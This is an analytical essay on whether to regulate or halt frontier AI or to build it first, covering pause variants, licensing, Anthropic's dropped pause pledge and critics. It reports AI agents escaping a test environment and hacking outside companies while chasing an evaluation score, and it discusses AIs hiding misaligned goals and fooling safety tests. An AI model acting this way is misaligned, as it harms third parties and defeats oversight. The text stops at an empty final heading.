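# Regulating or halting frontier AI compared with building it first

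## What the disagreement is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many people at these companies think it could end in catastrophe. A developer that thinks so can try to build the technology first and do it carefully, or it can support rules that would restrain every developer, including itself. But the rules may bind only the developers that were already careful, and a developer that builds first may find out too late that it didn't know how to make the technology safe.

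Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Whether anyone could do so safely depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. This was an alignment failure, because nobody had asked the agents to do it. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was small, but the worry is that a far more capable system could fail in the same way.

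Plans to restrain AI eventually turn to compute, meaning the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it. In a series of essays on the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, points out that frontier research needs large amounts of compute and that the chips come through a very specific supply chain. A government could therefore restrain AI by counting and controlling physical chips.

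### Build first or regulate first

The tech-first argument is that a careful developer should build powerful AI first, because regulation will not stop someone less careful from building it. The regulation-first argument is that effort should go into national or international regulation, up to a legally enforced halt, because this is easier to achieve than a solution to the alignment problem.

Most of the tech-first camp does not think AI is safe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but in the same interview he gave the tech-first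 reason for not slowing too much, which is that "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the chance of disaster will rise again. He and Coxon broadly agree about the danger but drew different conclusions about whether to keep building.

Other people think the danger is imaginary and oppose regulation for their own reasons. Carlsmith sets them aside because he is interested in objections to restraint that still hold if the danger is real. The two camps agree that it is real and disagree about how to respond.

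The two sides disagree largely about which is more likely, that governments and rivals will hold back or that engineers will solve alignment while competing with each other. Carlsmith argues that if a rival is going to rush ahead regardless, there can be a strong case for building frontier AI first. If the rival would hold back, rushing may only add an unnecessary risk. Both arguments therefore depend more on expectations about other people than on knowledge of AI.

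Few people hold either position in its pure form. Amodei asks for legislation while his company builds frontier AI. Carlsmith wants serious effort towards restraint, but disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to give up almost all technical work to campaign for it. The field as a whole can combine the two approaches, but a single company deciding whether to start its next training run has less room for compromise.

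### Five things people call a pause

People use the word "pause" for at least five arrangements, which differ in who has to obey, whether work continues in the meantime, and what ends the restraint.

The simplest kind of halt is a company's voluntary stop. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company can also promise a stop in advance. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments and gives their general form: if a model has capability X, the company will delay deployment or development until protections Y are in place.

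Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for one company to hold back. "Burning a lead" means that a company comfortably ahead of the next developer uses some of its lead time for safety work. "Dropping out of the race" means stopping even if the company falls behind. A cautious company can do either without anyone's permission. But burning a lead provides no more time than the lead itself, and dropping out leaves frontier development to the companies that continue.

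Several companies might stop together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause some of its research when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers, once notified, pause related work, and they resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. Versions of the scheme range from purely voluntary to legally required, so a pause could be a company's own decision, a result of regulation, or something in between.

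Pacing is slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without halting development. Amodei (2026) called for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But a strict enough pacing measure can amount to a pause. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes, among other things, that the government make AI companies use a minimum share of their compute to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves less for developing new ones. A 70 percent minimum would be pacing, but the group notes that a 100 percent minimum would essentially be a pause.

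Licensing lets development continue one step at a time, with permission. The developer has to produce a safety case, a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for its next step. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to expect safety cases at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the developer meets clear standards. He adds that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a related but milder measure, which Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes as an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

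A moratorium is a legally enforced halt on a defined kind of AI development, which might include only training runs above some amount of compute. A moratorium with conditions for lifting it starts to look like licensing, but the default is different. Under licensing, a developer that meets the standard may go ahead while its rivals are still trying, whereas a moratorium stops every developer, however good its own evidence, until the condition for lifting the halt holds. In practice, a licence whose standard no developer can meet also stops everyone. Carlsmith calls halting development red-lighting and allowing it green-lighting, and complains that plans to shut everything down tend to leave green-lighting for later.

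An indefinite ban has no set condition for lifting it. A legislature can still repeal it, and some advocates of a shutdown expect to work out the terms of a restart once the immediate danger has passed. A bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. An indefinite ban could also apply only to superintelligence, which could leave today's systems in use and allow a lot of work on narrower ones.

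A person can support one of these and oppose another without contradiction. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the same essay, which Common Dreams quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So his support for pacing is poor evidence that he, or anyone who agrees with him, would accept a moratorium.

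### Three meanings of consensus

Consensus-based governance means rules that take effect, or end, only when all or nearly all the relevant parties agree. Some people recommend it for AI and others dismiss it as hopeless, but they don't always mean the same thing by it.

They may mean agreement among all states. If a halt on AI development required every country to sign, any country could veto it, but an international regime doesn't have to work that way. Carlsmith describes a spectrum that runs from one powerful country imposing restraint on the rest of the world to every country joining voluntarily. The options in between include coalitions that reward countries for joining and penalise them for staying out. A sceptic who shows that the world's governments will never all agree has ruled out only the voluntary end of that spectrum, and would need a further argument against these coalitions.

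They may instead mean that a ban already in force, however it came about, should stay until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to resume development and the public accepts this. Carlsmith mentions "widespread scientific and public consensus" as one possible condition for ending a general halt, but he is wary of setting the bar so high. Delay has its own downsides, and requiring near-total agreement could prolong a halt after these outweighed the benefits.

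These two uses have opposite effects, so either camp could say "There should be consensus first." Requiring unanimity to begin a restraint suits those who want to build, because one refusal can block it, while requiring consensus to end it suits those who want to stop, because a determined minority of doubters can keep it in place.

The remaining sense is shared norms without law, where the people who do the work agree among themselves on what not to do. A common example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), scientists had halted such experiments over safety fears, and at the conference leading scientists and government experts prohibited some of them and designed rules for the others. Amodei has argued for something similar in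 AI. Since passing laws takes time, he wrote, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Norms can form quickly and no parliament has to ratify them, but they do little to restrain developers who don't share them, and those are the developers that proponents of the tech-first argument worry about.

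### The 2023 letter

The question drew wide public attention in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*), and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, advised on the text and signed it.

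The letter's signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The eventual aim was something close to licensing.

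The proposed six-month pause was narrower than many readers thought. The Future of Life Institute explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. It suggested total training computation as a workable measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", and it argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that the wider governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. As precedent, a footnote to the letter lists technologies that society had already paused, starting with human cloning.

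The labs kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk, the most famous signer, owns a frontier AI company, xAI. In September 2026, The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* still noted that a coordinated slowdown "has little precedent" in the industry. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them.

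The episode mainly tested whether competing companies would stop because outsiders asked them to, with no penalty for refusing. That is about the weakest form of restraint, and it is different from regulation. The institute suspected that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. No government took up the fallback, which is some evidence against the regulation-first view, though perhaps not much, since legislatures rarely act within six months on a danger they have only just heard about.

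By the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down but did not say when, or whether, anyone should use them. Their reason was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Developers that favor building first give the same reason for continuing. In November, Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

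## The argument for building powerful AI first

People usually put the tech-first argument in a sentence or two, but it needs five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon.
2. Regulation will not prevent this, or make it safe, in time.
3. The developer making the argument would be safer, or have better aims, than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. The first developer can turn its position into lasting safety for everyone.
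5. Joining the race does not add more danger than it removes.

Amodei's term "powerful AI" means roughly an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own indefinitely, and can run in many copies at once. The blogger Zvi quotes his definition in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

A developer can accept the first two premises and still be wrong to build powerful AI. Being certain that a rival will have dangerous AI in two years is not a reason to build it in one, unless the developer's AI would be safer and would somehow keep the rival's from doing harm.

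The case for premise 1 is that chips are widespread and methods keep improving and spreading, so each year more organisations could build powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the passage into a world with such AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, answers that no vision of the future is inevitable, however much money is behind it, and that the people who call AI unstoppable are the ones building it. Only a few companies do frontier work today, so premise 1 is partly a prediction about what a small number of people will decide.

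Recent American politics supports premise 2. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX". Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that safety discussions had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. But California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These rules are far from a halt, but they go further than a believer in premise 2 might have predicted in 2023. It is hard to say what governments would do after a serious accident.

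If both premises are true, the argument depends on the other three, and its main versions differ mostly in premise 4.

### What the first developer would do

In the most drastic version of the argument, the first powerful aligned AI is used for a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects AI to kill everyone, that the world would need such an act. He thinks that about two years after one developer has AI that could destroy the world, several others will have it too. An aligned AI that merely behaved well would therefore protect people for about two years, so its developer would have to use it to stop the others.

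Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI using tiny machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He uses it to show how much power such an act would take, not as a plan. Pivotal acts appeal partly because the AI would only have to be aligned well enough for one task. This might be easier than aligning a superintelligence in general, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will manage it.

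MIRI, once the main advocate of this idea, took premise 4 more literally than any other organisation. It no longer recommends that anyone try to be first and now campaigns for a treaty. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, outlines MIRI's proposal, under which the United States and China would cooperate to move all AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research.

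The second version of the argument is that safety-minded companies should be at the frontier. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety. A forum user, kouteiheika, quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei describes this as a middle way between not building, which would deprive people of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers, and building too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially.

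Anthropic calls the mechanism a "race to the top". As Anthropic has explained the plan, the company would commit itself to safeguards that became stricter as its models became more capable. Other companies would adopt similar policies, which would become industry standards and then perhaps law. When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would show the evidence to governments and rivals and urge them to act as well. The plan needs a company near the front, though not necessarily ahead of everyone. It is much weaker than a pivotal act because, until a government enforces the standards, nothing in the plan stops a developer from ignoring them.

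The third version concerns countries. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets powerful AI before autocracies do. The coalition would scale up quickly, secure its chip supply and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting this bargain than by competing. In this version, premise 4 depends on a bargain backed by overwhelming strength. Amodei still supports the chip policy. In November 2026 he asked for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centers, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026).

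A company or coalition could also use part of its lead for safety work and still be first. Amodei's 2026 essay on pacing comes close to this idea. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has put off training its next model until January 2027 and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, as Vedomosti reports. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but the promised minimum of six weeks is only about a tenth of the shortest delay Amodei thinks would help, which is one year.

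### Whether the careful developer is safer

Premise 3 requires only that the developer be safer than whoever would otherwise be first, not that it be safe. Some developers seem to take more care than others. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. If developers differ at all in safety, premise 3 is true of at least one of them.

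The difficulty is that nearly every developer can believe it is the one that should build first. Even Mistral, which came last in the index, can argue that its approach is safer. It told Axios that the method penalised open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls, and that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe was also a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

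People have also started companies because of this belief. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Some people who joined OpenAI later decided it was not careful enough and founded Anthropic. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, quoted in The Week, writes that Amodei thinks human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese government. Each founder may have been right about the predecessor, but the result so far is more companies in the race, all with staff who can sincerely say they are there to improve safety.

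A developer's belief that it is the safest is therefore poor evidence for premise 3. If five developers each believe this, at least four are wrong, and they may feel just as sure as the fifth. To support the premise, a developer would need something its rivals could not produce as easily, such as a good report from outside inspectors or a record of giving up money for safety.

When Coxon, who has seen more than one company, resigned, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic both cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He is only one person and had just quit, but two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for care, yet it had the same kind of accident as OpenAI. According to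 the same report, Anthropic announced within about a week of OpenAI's July disclosure that its own models had also got into real computer systems. Amodei considers the incidents at companies other than OpenAI less severe.

One reason may be that the companies build AI in much the same way. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei says that AI systems across the industry share training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". He was explaining why many competing AI systems would not reliably keep each other in check, but his point also limits premise 3. If the shared techniques don't work on superintelligence, a careful developer that relies on them will fail too, unless its care leads it to notice the problem in time and stop. Premise 3 is stronger for misuse than for alignment, because a company's good intentions affect whom it lets use its models and for what.

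The argument for the entente needs premise 3 to hold between countries. The three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe, so the index gives little support to the idea that democracies build AI more carefully. A better argument for the entente is that an autocracy could use powerful AI to make its rule permanent. A writer in Current Affairs calls this division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". The fear of a permanent autocracy seems to me a good reason only to keep such AI from autocracies. It does not show that a democracy's government, or a company inside it, would use the same power well.

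### Whether being first can make everyone safe

The effects of a pivotal act would have to last for years, so destroying hardware once would not be enough. If a developer melted the world's GPUs, factories could make more, and every government would regard the developer as an enemy. It is hard to see how a developer could prevent this for years without defeating the world's armies or taking over much of the work of governments. An AI that could do this safely might be no easier to align than a full superintelligence, which would remove the plan's main attraction. Defenders reply that the act need not be violent and that AI-driven persuasion, for instance, might work without provoking a war, but nobody has published a version that looks workable.

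The entente and the plan to spend a lead both require a lead that lasts, and a rival can erase one by stealing a copy of the finished model. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Amodei disclosed in November that his company had found more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, objects to the entente on more basic grounds. He expects whoever wins such a race to lose control of what they have built, so he calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

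Even if the first powerful AI is safe, someone could still build an unsafe one later, so Otto Barten, who favors regulation, argues that alignment alone is not enough. The usual answer is that good AI systems will defend against bad ones. Amodei himself doubts that this would always work, since some technologies may favor the attacker.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The race to the top is the only one of these plans that anyone has tried long enough to judge. Its main instrument was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

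On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that omitted the pledge, Semafor reported. In its announcement, the company explained at length why the old policy had become hard to keep, but did not say outright that it had dropped the pledge.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined them so loosely that it was sure to comply,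 but it wrote that this would have defeated the purpose.

An executive gave TIME a blunter reason, which Semafor quotes: unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires the company to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, risk reports that outsiders review in some circumstances.

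Some of the original plan worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and Anthropic credits such policies with shaping the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also built better filters against biological and chemical weapons because its own policy required them. But it withdrew its commitment to pause, the part of the plan that would have stopped a dangerous model, before ever having to act on it.

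This is a problem for any company that accepts the argument for building first. If it believes that a less careful rival will otherwise be first, it always has a reason to abandon any promise that would let that rival get ahead, and the reason is strongest when the race is close. Anthropic's delay of its next model shows that it can still choose to wait, but outsiders have less assurance that it will.

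### Whether joining makes the race worse

The trade-off in premise 5 can be put in one line. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a careless rival is first and *c* the chance if the careful developer is first. Let *q* be the chance that joining the race puts the careful developer ahead of that rival, and *a* the danger that joining adds, for instance because everyone tests less in order to keep up. Joining reduces the total danger only if

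*q* × (*r* − *c*) > *a*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if the rival wins and 20 percent if the careful developer wins, and that the careful developer has an even chance of winning. Joining the race then lowers the risk by five percentage points, but if it also speeds up the race and that adds six points, joining raises the risk overall. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rivals cannot speed them up much without doing more harm than good. Nobody has good estimates of any of these quantities, least of all *a*.

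Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that an institution adds danger as soon as it intends to carry out a pivotal act, such as shutting down all other AI projects by force. He counts hacking, sabotage, mass media campaigns and threats among the forceful methods. In his view, the institution has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions stop trusting it and won't cooperate. As it grows, its staff also begin to distrust each other, especially colleagues with more ordinary opinions. If it ever gets the technology, they will feel pressure to act before competitors can stop them, and may do something rash. Meanwhile, people who leave tell rival developers about the plan, and those developers, now afraid for their property and even their safety, take more risks themselves.

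Critch also argues that the first developer doesn't have to stop other projects itself. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets those projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI. But well before the first developer had an AI that could stop them, it would have other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should have some means of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare it.

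Yudkowsky and others replied by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Its dangers are easier to understand than those of AI and there is much less money in it, yet the world had not banned it. They doubted that a demonstration of AI would be more persuasive. Another reply was that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning a unilateral act without comparing it to the alternative. Even with those drawbacks, one developer acting alone might be far more likely to succeed than the major governments acting together. Others thought that companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter.

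Critch responded that his critics were judging the act without considering the years of preparation that must come before it. About a year later, the critic who had first raised gain-of-function research conceded a little, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. Most of this dispute is about premise 2. If governments can act on evidence, Critch's alternative is clearly better. Even if they can't, the harms he lists are still a reason to doubt that a pivotal act would go as planned.

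A company that only wants to set an example avoids the worst of this, since it threatens nobody, but it can still speed up the race. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which companies loosen their safety commitments to keep up, which speeds development and gives everyone a reason to loosen them further. A careful company may also make the work respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but argued that if they are building AI, anyone else can feel entitled to. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

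### The statement against Anthropic

The charge that Anthropic makes the race worse became a public campaign in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

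More than 1,000 people signed within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*. They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, Tegmark, and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's filing for the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude, its AI model, helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. A company that uses the speed of its self-improvement to attract investors will find it harder to slow down later.

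The signers agree on little else, and Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, doubts some of their motives. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, mainly objects that Anthropic might impose safety requirements on everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, agrees that the company seeks power but found the wording too strong to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said many safety groups privately agreed but kept quiet for fear of losing relationships or funding. The number and fame of the signers are therefore weak evidence about premise 5. The contrast between Anthropic's warnings and its sales pitch is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on who signed.

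*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The company had answered some of the charges earlier. When critics attacked a leaked draft of its proposed federal AI law in October, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the draft to leave states a larger role. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft came nowhere near such a standard.

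During the same dispute, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Amodei answered that the company's strategy had always been the race to the top, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). That fairly describes what Anthropic set out to do, but Calvin's question was whether it would keep its word when a rival was close behind, and the February policy change gives him some reason to ask.

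## The claim that regulation is easier than alignment

Regulation appeals to people who distrust voluntary commitments in large part because a company can drop its own promise when a rival gets close, but would still be bound by a law. Many of them also make the stronger claim that getting governments to restrain AI is easier than working out how to align a superintelligence.

People who make this claim usually start from despair about alignment. One participant in a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's views took him to give alignment no chance, but gave a serious attempt at policy a better than 50 percent chance of success. The participant argued that if alignment looks impossible even with thirty years and vast amounts of money, even a very hard policy looks easy by comparison. If a frontier project costs more than a billion dollars, perhaps fewer than twenty firms in the Western world could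 run one, which is few enough for a government to inspect. These firms would have a lot to lose from breaking the law, and each would have a reason to report rivals that did.

These are fair reasons to think that AI would be easier to police than banking, for example. The comparison with alignment is weaker support for regulation, because a policy can be easier than alignment and still almost certainly fail, as when alignment has no chance and the policy has a 2 percent chance. Anyone who gives alignment a decent chance can reject the argument at its first step. The argument also compares alignment as it stands now with a policy that governments pursue seriously, and getting governments to do that is most of the difficulty.

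### Four measures of tractability

"More tractable" could mean that an effort is more likely to succeed before dangerous AI arrives, that an extra person or dollar improves its odds more, that people can tell whether it has worked, or that it does less harm if it only partly succeeds. Regulation isn't better than alignment in all of these ways.

Some forecasts leave little time for either regulation or alignment. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will do all AI research itself. In November his group said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of a verified slowdown deal between the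 United States and China, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but won't have enough on the current course. So on his estimates both efforts will probably fail, and regulation isn't clearly easier. But a slowdown would also give alignment researchers more time, which a simple comparison of the two probabilities leaves out.

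Carlsmith points out that, for someone choosing what to work on, the effect of added effort matters more than the overall odds. An unlikely treaty can be worth pursuing if extra work makes it noticeably more likely. The early steps seem cheap. In less than a year, and with almost no money, a small Dutch nonprofit called the Existential Risk Observatory placed several op-eds in leading newspapers and met the chair of a parliamentary committee, though this is still far from getting a law passed.

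Added effort may help alignment more than regulation, because AI systems can do a growing share of alignment research. Carlsmith calls restraint an "especially political problem" that depends on the decisions of people and institutions, so AI labor may help less with it. Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was already writing almost all of the research code. In an informal poll, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. A commenter on Leike's post doubted that AI labor adds up the way human labor does, because separate groups of human scientists make different mistakes and can correct each other, while many copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake and then approve it. If the commenter is right, a large increase in AI labor could produce a lot of alignment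 research but only modestly improve anyone's ability to trust it.

Alignment's biggest disadvantage is that it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded. Kokotajlo worries most that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. David Krueger, an AI researcher, writes in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that no set of tests would show that an AI will not "go rogue", and that a developer can design an AI to fool any particular test. Regulators could verify a halt more easily, because most of the relevant chips are in large data centers and regulators would not have to test the resulting AI to know that a training run was forbidden.

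Licensing doesn't have this advantage. A regulator who reads a safety case has to answer the same question as an alignment researcher, and under an international agreement American and Chinese regulators would have to agree on the answer. This is one reason Krueger thinks stopping AI would be easier than regulating its development. A commenter on his essay replied that weak tests are a good argument for mandatory high standards, and asked what would happen if AI companies spent half their resources on safety cases. The commenter also expects a pause to push development into secret projects, while safety testing would keep it in companies that outsiders can see. Mandatory high standards may be a better policy than a halt, but this policy can't be much easier than alignment, because nobody could meet the standards without first solving a good part of the alignment problem.

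Partial failure is usually less harmful in regulation than in alignment. Developers can survive and learn from alignment failures in today's models, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. A moratorium that collapses after five years has still delayed development by five years. How abruptly it collapses depends on what infrastructure the parties left in place. Krueger argues that if they had dismantled the chip supply chain, a violator would need years to rebuild it, which would leave time to negotiate. If the chips were still running under agreed rules, a violator might need only days to resume development.

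Weak or badly aimed laws are another kind of partial failure. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* starts from the position that the world should ban superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. It says light rules may be easier to pass but would probably do little directly to prevent extinction. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that laws passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass the ones that would matter, and that describing a technology as extremely dangerous may encourage governments to invest in it. Campaigning for regulation could therefore do more harm than good, though this seems a smaller danger than releasing a superintelligence that its makers wrongly think is aligned.

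### Doubts about whether regulation works

Sceptics of regulation reject the assumption that passing a law would stop anyone. *Why I am skeptical of AI regulation as an x-risk mitigation* asks readers to think of a large company that broke a regulation and consider whether it stopped. Often it paid a fine instead, sometimes one smaller than the profit from the violation. This is tolerable for most harms, because a rule that makes them rarer does some good. Such a rule is much less useful against an existential catastrophe, which only has to happen once.

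The sceptic allows some exceptions. The United States strictly enforces its export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can't sell its latest generation to China. According to the essay, anyone with a proposal for AI should explain why it would work as well as these controls do. One reader replied that regulation needs "teeth", meaning strong enforcement plus either audits or reliable passive monitoring.

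Another reader suggested that regulation of a global technology tends to work when it serves national security and to fail when it doesn't. The exceptions fit this fairly well, since export controls hold back a rival while a moratorium holds back the country's own industry. Governments subsidise fossil fuels because the harm comes later and elsewhere, and *AI regulation is unsafe* predicts that they will treat AI the same way, regulating private companies while racing to put AI into their own militaries. A government that came to see superintelligence as a threat to itself would have different incentives, but almost all of the sceptics' evidence comes from governments that had no such fear.

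In the forum discussion, sceptics again pointed to gain-of-function research, which governments had not reliably stopped. An American moratorium covered only federal funding and ended after three years. The policy advocate replied that an old and stubborn agency oversees that research, whereas officials dealing with AI were still asking experts what to do. That reply has become weaker since AI companies grew rich enough to lobby on a large scale.

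A sceptic also asked how a ban would be worded in enough detail to be a law. An office that approves programs would need staff who can tell dangerous programs from harmless ones. A law against building AI that kills people would not stop a developer who sincerely expects its AI to be harmless. The sceptic was more hopeful about a limit on compute, provided that dangerous AI does need a lot of it.

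### Why Barten thinks alignment is not enough

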